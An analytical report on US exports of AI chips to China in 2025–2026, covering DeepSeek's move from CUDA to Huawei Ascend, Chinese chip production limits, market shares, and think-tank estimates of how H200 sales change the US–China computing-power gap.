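CUDA kept some of its advantage during this transition. DeepSeek tested one of V4's most important kernels on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but at first it published only the CUDA version. It also designed its TileLang tools so that their results could match handwritten CUDA kernels bit for bit, which made CUDA the standard of correctness even in a project meant to move away from it.

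In December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to run inference for V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips and said the chips already carry substantial live traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and the chips then generated about 138 tokens a second for each stream.

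These figures show that Ascend chips can run a demanding commercial service, but the work was lighter than the long inputs suggest. DeepSeek had already processed 97.2 percent of the input tokens and stored the results, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). That left about 2,800 new tokens in an average request. DeepSeek also did not say what share of its traffic runs on Ascend, so "substantial" could mean anything from a tenth of it to most of it.

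The same Chinese news site estimated the remaining performance gap. Each Ascend card earns DeepSeek about 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, roughly a third of what a top Nvidia chip would earn, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026). The site had to infer which Nvidia chip DeepSeek used for comparison, so the ratio is approximate. If the ratio is right, the Ascend card makes commercial sense when it costs less than about a third as much as the Nvidia chip to buy and run, or when DeepSeek cannot get enough Nvidia chips.

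### Whether AI-written code lowers the porting cost

AI can already do part of the porting. *AscendCraft* (2026) presents a method for generating Ascend kernels automatically. The Shenzhen team built an AI agent, AuraKernel, that rewrites slow Ascend kernels and uses a mathematical solver to choose how to divide up the data. The agent and better ways of sharing the work among chips both contributed to the rise from 11.67 to 34.22 percent of theoretical speed.

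AI is well suited to porting CUDA code because the original version provides correct answers to check the new one against. An agent can write a kernel, compare its output with the original's, time it and try again. It is harder to automate the search for faults that appear only under heavy load or when a model runs across thousands of chips. AI is therefore likely to cut the cost of moving inference sooner than the cost of moving a large training run.

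Easier porting weakens lock-in to CANN as well as to CUDA. A company that has moved to CANN could also use AI to move its code back to CUDA if American chips became attractive and reliable again. This would reduce both the risk to Washington of temporarily losing Chinese developers and the benefit of keeping them.

### Whether lock-in needs new sales

Chinese developers can keep using CUDA without legal purchases of new chips. Those who already own Nvidia chips can use them for years, smugglers supply more, and other companies rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. In its August 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP recommended controlled rental as a way to lock in Chinese customers. Cloud companies can check who their customers are, record what they run and block attempts to train the most advanced models, which a chip exporter cannot do after delivery.

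Events support the committee on this point, since leading Chinese developers were still training on American chips in 2026, more than three years after the first controls. But these sources will not sustain lock-in indefinitely. Old chips wear out or become too slow, and the American rule of November 2026 restricts renting chips abroad. Engineers also write new kernels mainly for the chips their company is adding. If most of those come from Huawei, engineers will gradually start writing for CANN first. Lock-in therefore requires a continuing supply of Nvidia computing power, and licensed exports are only one way to provide it.

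New sales do not guarantee lock-in either. In the same quarter as Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China, DeepSeek released its libraries for Huawei's Ascend chips and DeepInfer, a program for serving models that runs on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). Those sales may have slowed DeepSeek's work on software for Huawei's chips, but they did not stop it.

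Developers who move to Huawei may still want Nvidia chips. The founder of MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, said in December 2026 that limited computing power had been the biggest constraint on its new M4 model (Chi and Xu, 2026, *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*). A company that short of chips has reason to use both Huawei's and Nvidia's.

### The industry's reply

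Supporters of the sales answer, as Huang did in 2025, that export controls caused the migration. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, adds in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* that changing platforms causes costly delays, so developers who have left CUDA may not want to return.

The timing fits this account, since Meituan began its adaptation in 2023, soon after the first controls. 凤凰网 also writes that many Chinese AI companies still look for the best computing power they can get, except in extreme circumstances. An engineer told the site that adapting to different companies' chips greatly increases the workload. Without the controls, few companies would have had a commercial reason to do this extra work.

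But selling H200s now would not necessarily undo the effect. DeepSeek has already done much of the work of moving inference, and its published code makes the move easier for others. If developers are as reluctant to switch back as ITIF expects, the sales came too late for them. Chinese officials are also trying to prevent a new dependence. Wang and Delach recount that the state newspaper People's Daily published an interview in July 2025 warning that Nvidia uses CUDA to lock in customers and calling for a Chinese alternative.

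The argument for selling is stronger for companies that have not yet moved their training. They still have most of the porting work ahead of them, and a steady supply of H200s could persuade them to put it off. But they would have to believe that the supply will last, and they have seen it stop twice in less than two years.

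## Whether an American chip takes a sale from a Chinese chipmaker

Supporters of the dependence strategy also expect it to hold Huawei back. They assume that each chip Nvidia sells takes a sale from a Chinese company, along with the revenue and experience the sale would have brought. This can only happen if the Chinese company has a chip to sell. In 2025 and 2026, Chinese chipmakers sold most of what they could make, so American chips mostly added to China's supply.

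### The production-limited and demand-limited cases

Suppose, with invented figures, that Chinese companies want 100,000 AI chips in a year and Nvidia sells them 30,000. Suppose also that all the chips are equally powerful and that buyers take Nvidia's first.

Suppose Chinese buyers want 100,000 chips and Nvidia sells them 30,000. If Chinese chipmakers can make only 40,000, their sales are production-limited. They sell all 40,000 with or without Nvidia, so all of Nvidia's chips add to China's total. If they can make 120,000, their sales are demand-limited. Nvidia's chips reduce their sales from 100,000 to 70,000, and China ends up with the same number of chips either way. If they can make 80,000, 10,000 of Nvidia's chips replace Chinese ones and the other 20,000 add to the total.

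| Chinese capacity | Chinese sales without Nvidia | Chinese sales with Nvidia | Chinese sales lost | Chips added to China's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 0 | 30,000 |
| 80,000 | 80,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 120,000 | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30,000 | 0 |

Competition from Nvidia can hurt Chinese chipmakers even if they sell every chip they make. If they sell 40,000 chips but have to cut the price of each from $20,000 to $16,000, their revenue falls from $800 million to $640 million. They may also lose their most useful customers. Epoch AI, a research group, argues that Chinese developers who run advanced models on Huawei's Ascend chips expose bottlenecks that Huawei can then fix. If those developers buy from Nvidia and less demanding customers buy the Ascends instead, Huawei sells as many chips but learns less about how to improve them.

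### How many chips Huawei makes

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Congress the administration's estimate of Huawei's output in June 2025, saying that its capacity for advanced AI chips that year would be "at or below 200,000", as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. A month later the House Select Committee on the CCP used this estimate to argue that banning the H20 was unlikely to push buyers towards Chinese chips, because Chinese companies could not produce them on Nvidia's scale.

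Huawei sold about four times as many chips as Kessler's estimate allowed. *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the market research firm IDC counted roughly 812,000 in 2025. Much of the difference probably came from a stockpile of more than 2.9 million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) made by TSMC, which Huawei collected by getting around export controls, according to SemiAnalysis figures reported by The Decoder. Kessler may have counted only what Chinese factories could make. Huawei therefore had more sales to lose to the H20 than the administration's estimate implied.

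By December 2025 officials had reversed their view. When they weighed the H200 decision, they reportedly expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" Ascend 910C chips in 2026. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) replied in a letter to Lutnick that the 910C depended on processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, and that China might not be able to make it at scale.

Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double the 2025 number, and up to 1.6 million dies for all its Ascend chips, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. At two dies per chip, 1.6 million dies are enough for about 800,000 chips. Epoch AI's later estimate is higher because Huawei introduced a new chip that needs less scarce memory.

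| Period | Estimate by | What it covers | Huawei chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Commerce Department | Production capacity | 200,000 or fewer |
| 2025 | IDC | Shipments | 812,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | Production | 800,000 |
| 2026 | White House officials | Capacity for the 910C alone | "A few million" |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | Production of all Ascends | 1.5 million |
| First half of 2026 | IDC | Shipments | 572,000 |

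Nearly every American chip sold to China would add to the country's supply if Huawei could make only 200,000 chips, the lower of the administration's two estimates, but many would replace Huawei's if it could make several million, the higher estimate. Huawei's actual output in both years fell between the two, so we can't tell from the estimates alone which case applied.

### The limits on Chinese production

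The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity.

Epoch AI reached its figure of 1.5 million Ascends by working out how much memory Huawei could get from each source. About 430,000 are 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and 320,000 are a new model, the 950DT, with Chinese or smuggled HBM. The other 750,000 are 950PRs, which probably use ordinary memory. The 950PR reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes a second, a third of the H200's speed. A buyer who wants an H200 for its fast memory would therefore be more likely to settle for a 910C or 950DT, and Huawei cannot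 make more of those without more HBM.

Analysts disagree about whether China also lacks manufacturing capacity. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC, the contract manufacturer that makes Huawei's dies, would have enough capacity for Huawei's Ascend chips by the end of 2025. But *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, July 2026) called SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. Both may be right. The Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity in Huawei's favour, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the House committee cites, so the shortage would fall mainly on Huawei's smaller rivals.

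SMIC is also slow, taking about eight months to turn a wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates reported by Tom's Hardware. When Washington halted H20 sales in April 2025, Huawei could have sold chips already in production, but a wafer SMIC started in response would not have become a finished chip until about December.

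### How much Chinese chipmakers gained from the H20 halt

Bernstein's *中国AI芯片大报告* (July 2025) estimated that the H20 ban would cut Nvidia's sales that year by about $16.8 billion but raise Chinese chipmakers' sales by only $1.5 billion. The investment research firm's model compares Chinese demand with each chipmaker's supply, in dollars, and draws on conversations with companies in the supply chain.

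By that estimate, Chinese chipmakers picked up about 9 cents of every dollar Nvidia lost. Bernstein also expected them to keep the $1.5 billion after H20 sales resumed, because China would still be $2.5 billion worth of chips short of what it wanted. These are forecasts, but they come from analysts who advise investors on both Nvidia and its Chinese rivals and have no obvious stake in the policy.

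### The two institutes' predictions

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) the day before Trump approved H200 sales to China. It argues that Huawei's output would fall well short of Chinese demand even at its peak, so American chips would add to China's total supply. It also expects Beijing to support its chipmakers whatever the US does, through subsidies, rules requiring some buyers to choose Chinese chips, and limits on foreign chips in critical infrastructure.

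ITIF agrees with Huang that a ban helps Chinese chipmakers, because it gives them a protected market. Selling the H200 would divert revenue from Chinese chipmakers to American companies, which could spend it on research.

ITIF adds that China already had more computing capacity than it was using. If so, China might be closer to the demand-limited case. But ITIF also describes strong Chinese demand for the H200, which suggests that the unused capacity was not the kind AI developers wanted.

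Chinese chipmakers should still sell out when American chips arrive if the Institute for Progress is right, but should lose sales or have to lower their prices if ITIF is right. Both institutes would expect Chinese chipmakers to grow while few American chips arrive, so a rising Chinese market share is weak evidence for either view.

ITIF and the Institute for Progress also draw different lessons from the Chinese government's decision to tell companies not to buy the H20. ITIF concludes that the American ban had given China what it wanted. But the episode fits the Institute for Progress's view better, because it shows that China can protect its chipmakers even when the United States is willing to sell.

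### Market shares in 2026

Chinese chipmakers took a much larger share of the market in the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025) gives Bernstein's estimates for earlier years and its forecast for 2026.

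| Period | Analyst | Basis | Nvidia's share | Huawei's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Bernstein | Estimate | 66% | Not given |
| 2025 | Bernstein | Estimate | 54% | Not given |
| 2025 | IDC | Chips shipped | 55% | 20% |
| First half of 2026 | IDC | Chips shipped | 34% | 28% |
| 2026 | Bernstein | Forecast of December 2025 | 8% | About 50% |

IDC counts a weak chip the same as a powerful one, so its market shares are a poor guide to revenue or computing power. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC also doesn't specify which products make up Nvidia's 34 percent or whether they include Blackwell chips. According to Legis1, very few licensed H200s had shipped by mid-July, so they can have made up only a small part of that share.

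IDC's fuller figures seem at first to support ITIF. IDC divides AI chips into graphics processors, the type Nvidia makes, and other designs, such as Huawei's. *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026) reports that shipments of graphics processors fell 26 percent, while shipments of the other designs rose nearly 80 percent to just over a million. These changes imply that Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips than a year earlier and that the other designs gained about 450,000, so Chinese chips replaced most of Nvidia's lost shipments.

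But Chinese chipmakers had also expanded production, and if chips were scarce, they would have sold the extra ones anyway. Total shipments in China rose by only about 5 percent, to 2 million, while Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to July. Chinese demand for AI chips probably also grew much faster than 5 percent, which would have caused a shortage.

### Prices and shortages after the H200 arrived

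Prices are a better test than market shares because a company losing sales to a competitor rarely raises its prices. Nvidia sold China the $2.4 billion of licensed chips between late July and late October 2026, and Chinese chipmakers raised their prices in the same months. Huawei raised its quoted price for the 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255), and its rival Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 percent, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026).

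Part of the increase came from the rising cost of HBM. Chipmakers with unsold stock would have struggled to pass on so much of that cost, but Huawei had none. In August, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported that Chinese chips still could not fully replace the H200. In October, Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said that Ascend production was still far from meeting Chinese demand and urged suppliers to work faster, according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (虎嗅网, 2026). A seller may exaggerate demand for its products, but Xu was also admitting that Huawei could not fill its orders.

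The test was small, since at an assumed price of $30,000 each, Nvidia's $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, compared with the 572,000 that Huawei shipped in six months. Some of Nvidia's chips may not have entered mainland China, because buyers had to keep most of their licensed chips elsewhere, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. A million H200s might have had a different effect, but the evidence from the chips that did arrive favours the Institute for Progress.

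ITIF's argument is stronger on customers and money. ByteDance and Alibaba were among the four largest buyers of the H20 in 2024, and by March 2026 both planned to order Huawei's 950PR, according to RTHK (2026). Huawei expected AI chip revenue of about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, based on orders it had already received, according to Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026). Without orders from ByteDance and Alibaba, Huawei would probably have sold those chips to other buyers in a shortage, but it would have learned less from those buyers.

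Scarcity also lets Huawei charge more. The price of a 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000, 虎嗅网 reports. An extra 20,000 yuan on each of the 750,000 chips that Huawei planned to ship would come to about $2.2 billion. The real gain is smaller, since Huawei sold some chips at the old price and paid more for memory. Large sales of H200s could have reduced that gain without taking any sales from Huawei. Losing the extra income would slow Huawei down only if money were its main constraint, and for now it is shorter of HBM.

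### When demand could become the limit

The displacement argument will become stronger if Chinese chipmakers catch up with demand. In July 2025 Bernstein thought this could happen by 2027 as Chinese factories expanded, and expected it to put downward pressure on prices. In another Bernstein forecast, reported by Aigazine, supply overtakes demand in 2028, when Chinese chipmakers produce $91 billion of AI chips against demand of $88 billion.

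A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could delay it further. Bernstein named factory capacity and packaging as the main bottlenecks in 2025, whereas Epoch AI expects Chinese chip output to fall to what domestic and smuggled HBM can support once the stockpile of foreign HBM runs out. CXMT is likely to expand HBM production quickly, from about 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, but Huawei has to share that supply with other Chinese chip designers.

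American chips would then start to take sales from Huawei, which is the aim of the dependence strategy. But the Chinese government could also shut them out with much less harm to Chinese companies, because those companies could buy enough chips at home.

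## How much computing power the sales add

Because Chinese chipmakers sold nearly all they could make in 2026, most American chips sold to China added to its computing power. The best-known estimates of how much these sales could add come from the Institute for Progress. It estimates that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would add 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China in 2026, compared with 1.2 to 6.7 times as much if H200 sales were unlimited. These estimates depend heavily on how many chips China buys and how many it would have smuggled anyway.

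### Converting chips to a common unit

A country's computing power is a sum over all the types of chip it has:

computing power = sum of (number of chips of each type × performance of that type)

Analysts often measure a chip's performance in H100-equivalents, dividing its top speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* takes this method from Epoch AI. The H200 calculates exactly as fast as the H100, so it counts as one. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, count Huawei's Ascend 910C as 0.76 and the B300, Nvidia's top Blackwell chip, as about 2.5. On that scale, 100,000 910Cs equal 76,000 H100s or about 30,000 B300s.

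Top speed overstates how fast the Chinese chips run in practice. The Shenzhen team that trained a DeepSeek model on 910Cs had to rewrite software to reach even a third of that speed.

### Why the number format matters

The 8-bit format is called FP8. Blackwell chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, or FP4, which is faster but causes larger rounding errors. A B300 performs 5,000 trillion operations a second in FP8 and 15,000 trillion in FP4. The H200 and the 910C have no circuits for FP4 arithmetic, so using 4-bit numbers doesn't make them faster.

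| Chip | FP8 speed (trillion operations per second) | H100-equivalents in FP8 | H100-equivalents if Blackwells use FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Ascend 910C | About 1,500 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B300 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 7.6 |

A B300 is therefore worth two and a half H200s at FP8 or seven and a half at FP4. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress knew of no leading company that had trained a large model at full FP4 speed. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, mix 4-bit numbers with longer ones, so the chip has to run them on its slower FP8 circuits.

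FP4 circuits can speed up only part of inference. They can help while a model processes a prompt, when the limit is usually calculation speed. While the model generates an answer, the limit is usually how fast the chip can read from memory. An H200 has no FP4 circuits, but it can get most of the benefit by storing the parameters as 4-bit numbers and calculating in FP8. Storing them in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the data it has to read.

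In late 2025, FP8 was a fairer basis than FP4 for comparing H200s with Blackwells. FP4 will matter more as American developers learn to train with it, though Huawei has also announced chips with FP4 circuits.

### How the Institute for Progress got its ratios

The starting figures come from *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025), which forecast that American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026 and Chinese companies the equivalent of 167,000. The paper assumed that American buyers get 75 percent of the American chips that do not go to China, and buyers in partner countries get the rest. If none are sold to China, the United States gets the equivalent of 5.17 million B300s, 31 times China's output.

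That comparison used TPP, which includes the B300's FP4 speed but counts each 4-bit operation as half an 8-bit one. If only FP8 speed is counted, the same Chinese chips equal about 250,000 B300s, and the ratio falls to 21. The institute got the higher figure, 49, by assuming that about 70 percent of American computing power could use FP4 and would triple in speed. This multiplies the American total by 2.4 without adding any chips.

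For the export scenarios, the institute estimated how much Chinese companies would spend. In the lowest case, they spend enough to buy 26 percent of Nvidia's planned output, the same percentage as China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. In the middle case, they spend enough to buy 45 percent of Nvidia's output, an estimate based on China's stockpiling of chipmaking equipment in 2024. In the highest case, they spend enough to buy 45 percent of the whole American industry's output.

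The same money buys less computing power in H200s than in Blackwells. An H200 server performs 16 quadrillion FP8 operations a second and a Blackwell B300 server performs 36 quadrillion, so a buyer needs 2.25 H200 servers to match one B300 server. Based on rental prices, those H200 servers cost 23 percent more than the B300 server. They also need 2.25 times as much networking equipment and about 1.5 times as much electricity. Servers make up 71 percent of a training cluster's cost, networking 19 percent and energy 10 percent, so an H200 cluster costs about 45 percent more than a B300 cluster with the same computing power. The institute rounds this to 50 percent and assumes that Chinese buyers get 70 percent of the computing power that the same money would have bought in Blackwells.

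In the lowest case, that comes to about two million H200s. Together with its own chips and some smuggled Blackwells, China would have about 1.3 million B300-equivalents, and the United States would have about four times as much computing power. The main text of the December report puts the American advantage at 4.0 down to 1.3 times in FP8 and 6.7 down to 2.1 times with FP4. Its summary combines these into one range of 6.7 to 1.2.

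The bottom of that range is very unlikely because it would require Google and Amazon, which normally only rent out their own AI chips, to start selling them to China. It would also require chip factories to be so short of capacity that every chip made for China meant one fewer for other customers.

The comparison also overstates what exports do, because the 21-to-49 baseline has no smuggling and the export scenarios do.

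### Adding one million H200s

The institute forecasts that the United States will add about 13.1 million H100-equivalents of computing power in 2026 and China about 630,000, measured at FP8 precision. Selling China one million H200s would add one million H100-equivalents, raising its total to 1.63 million, 2.6 times as much as without the sale. The United States would then add 8 times as much computing power as China, down from 21 times. If American companies made full use of FP4, the ratio would fall from 49 to about 19.

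The result depends on the smuggling assumption. The institute estimates that smugglers brought about 4 percent of American AI chip production into China in 2024. The same share of 2026 production would be equivalent to about 700,000 H100s, more than China's forecast domestic output.

| Case (FP8) | China's new computing power (million H100-equivalents) | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| No sales, no smuggling | 0.63 | 21 |
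| One million H200s, no smuggling | 1.63 | 8.0 |
| No sales, smuggling at the 2024 rate | 1.33 | 9.8 |
| One million H200s and smuggling | 2.33 | 5.6 |

If China is also smuggling in chips, the million H200s increase its new computing power by 75 percent instead of 160 percent. If Chinese companies stopped smuggling because they could buy legally, the advantage would fall only from 9.8 to 8.0. The denial strategy therefore depends on preventing smuggling as well as refusing licences.

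*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that the volume cap in the January 2026 American rule allows sales of about 890,000 chips to China.

### Why the H20 was worth more than its TPP suggests

The ratios above count only processing speed, which is a suitable measure for training. H20s add little computing power by that measure. The Institute for Progress estimates that Nvidia made about 1.46 million H20s in 2024 and 2025, and their combined processing speed equals that of 218,000 H100s, while their combined memory bandwidth equals that of 1.74 million H100s.

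Bandwidth matters most for reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. At one byte per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 175 seconds to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning for a single user on an H20, 209 seconds on an H100 and 146 seconds on an H200. The H20 is faster at this task than the H100, a far more powerful chip that Nvidia could not sell to China.

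Serving many users at once helps less with such models, because for every new token the chip must also reread a separate record of each user's earlier tokens, called the key-value cache. In Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, this record grows to about 1.6 gigabytes per user after 10,000 tokens. Longer reasoning therefore keeps memory bandwidth important even when a service has many users.

Training a reasoning model also requires inference. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model attempt many problems and rewards the attempts that succeed. Generating those attempts puts the same load on memory. A company with H20s could use them for that work and save its faster processors for the rest.

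The H200 has 40 percent of a B300's FP8 speed but 60 percent of its memory bandwidth, so H200 sales would shrink the American advantage in inference more than the training figures suggest.

### What more computing power buys

Developers can use extra chips to train larger models. Since 2010, the computing power used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, mostly because developers built larger clusters, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). A cluster of 100,000 H200s running at a third of its top speed for 90 days would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is roughly 120 times what it takes to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. A million H200s could do ten runs of that larger size at once.

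Most of the chips would probably be used for research. Phillips-Robins (2025) points out in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research, not for training or running its public models. Researchers test new designs and training methods on smaller models, and more chips let them run more experiments at the same time. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) expects this to matter more as AI systems do more of the research themselves, because extra chips would then run more AI researchers as well as more experiments.

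More chips also let a company serve more users. The Chinese developer Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers after launching its Kimi K3 model in 2026, to save computing power for existing subscribers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*. Phillips-Robins argues that the benefits compound, since better products bring in revenue that pays for more research.

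Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, calculates in *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* that selling China three million H200s would at least triple the computing power it could add in 2026. A sale of that size would roughly restore China's old share of Nvidia's revenue. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* adds that China could not produce as much computing power itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. McGuire worries that Chinese companies would catch up with American developers and build data centres abroad. *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that executives at leading American AI companies expected new competition outside China from Alibaba and others.

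Phillips-Robins agrees that millions of H200s could upend the race but thinks a few hundred thousand would leave the United States well ahead. He and McGuire disagree more about how many chips the administration would approve than about what effect a given number would have.

Computing power does not turn into better models at a fixed rate. In November 2026, the Hoover Institution's *America and China* put the American advantage in computing capacity at about seven times and the lead of American models at six to nine months. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, a sevenfold gap equals about 20 months of growth. Chinese developers have apparently made up more than half of that gap in other ways, such as by using more efficient methods and learning from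 American models. This makes the ratio of computing capacity a less reliable measure of who is ahead, but it also suggests that these developers would use extra chips well.

### Whether the H200 is too old to matter

ITIF replies that selling the H200 would give China good American chips but not the best. The H200's Hopper design dates from 2022, the newer Blackwell design has overtaken it, and Nvidia planned to release the next generation, Rubin, in 2026.

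When training models, a buyer can make up for the H200's age by spending more. The Institute for Progress found that 18 of the 20 most powerful known clusters in December 2025 still ran mainly on Hopper chips. A Chinese company that builds a cluster of H200s pays about 50 percent more for the same FP8 performance, and the Chinese government could cover part of the difference.

Inference costs are harder to settle. Nvidia advertised that Blackwell systems run models 30 times as fast as the H200. The institute divides that figure by 2 because Nvidia compared Blackwell at FP4 with the H200 at FP8, by 3.5 because Nvidia assumed poor links between the H200s, and by 2.5 because H200s are cheaper. That leaves Blackwell 1.7 times as fast per dollar.

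The adjustment for links is doubtful because it relies on connecting far more than eight H200s through Nvidia's fastest links, and Nvidia no longer appears to sell the equipment for that. Without such links, industry experts told the institute, H200s would typically cost 2.5 to 5 times as much as Blackwells for running large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's leading models are this type, so ITIF's reply is strong in the case of the companies that would most want the chips.

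A given number of H200s also matters less every year. Developers have typically used a generation of chips to train leading models for about four years. On that pattern, they would use Hopper chips, including the H200, until the end of 2026. Nvidia now releases a new generation almost annually, and if world capacity keeps growing 3.3 times a year, a million H200s' share of it will fall by more than two-thirds in the year after delivery.

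But Chinese buyers compare the H200 with the other chips they can get. It has about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50 percent more memory bandwidth, and when Trump approved its sale, Huawei did not plan to match it until late 2027.

### Whether China could rent or build the same capacity

Phillips-Robins expects that if sales stay in the low hundreds of thousands, many of the H200s will replace chips that Chinese developers would have smuggled or used remotely, for example in Malaysia. A company that buys 10,000 H200s and stops renting 10,000 gains control over its chips but no computing power. The American rule of November 2026 weakens this argument because it makes chips harder to rent abroad, so each sale adds more computing power.

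Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* acknowledges that Chinese developers can also train on domestic chips, at a higher cost, when Western ones are hard to get. In 2026 the Chinese AI company Z.ai switched on a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips. If it had the same computing power per megawatt as Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, filling it would take about 630,000 Huawei 910C chips, more than three-quarters of all the AI chips Huawei shipped in 2025. Tom's Hardware concludes that China can put up a data centre building this size much faster than it can make the chips to fill it.

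More factories will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Nvidia would then produce about 99 times as much computing power as Huawei. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

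### Whether sales to China reduce American supply

H200s and Blackwells need the same type of memory, similar packaging and similar manufacturing lines. When these are scarce, making chips for China can leave fewer for American customers. Defenders of the sales reply that a cap on exports prevents this.

The arithmetic mostly supports them. An H200 contains one processor die and a B300 contains two, so if dies were the scarce part, a million H200s would displace 500,000 B300s. American buyers would lose three-quarters of those B300s, equivalent in computing power to about 950,000 H100s out of a total of 13.1 million. With no smuggling, the American advantage would then be 7.4 to 1 instead of 8.0 to 1.

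But this is a minor part of the denial argument. Nearly all of the fall from 21 comes from China's gains, and a cap reduces those gains only if the cap is low.

### How the forecasts compare with 2026

The Institute for Progress' forecast of Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's has held up well. Its figures imply that Nvidia would produce about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026, measured in FP8. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) put the gap at roughly 25 times in September. Huawei probably made more chips than the institute expected, so Nvidia must have beaten the institute's forecast too.

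The assumption of no smuggling has held up less well. The United States had about five times China's total computing power in mid-2025. By autumn 2026, the Hoover Institution put the ratio at seven and Parrack put it at nine. If the combined total grew at the world rate, the United States must have added 8 to 11 times as much computing power as China over that period. The table's figure for smuggling without sales, 9.8, falls within that range, while the figure that assumes no smuggling, 21, is well above it. These totals may not all count the same chips, so the match is only approximate.

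Cottier and Bye used satellite images to estimate the computing power of the Horinger site, one of the largest data centres in China. They used the cooling equipment to work out how much electricity the servers could draw, and Huawei's sales over time to infer which chips were inside. They left out one of the three zones because it had too little cooling for AI chips. They estimate that the site runs about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, which together have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

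SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre by computing power, has about 14 times as much as the Huawei Horinger site in China. Electricity explains only part of the difference. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists 170 megawatts for the Chinese site's computers, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists about 946 megawatts for Colossus 2. Colossus 2 has 5.6 times the power and gets 2.5 times as much computing out of each megawatt.

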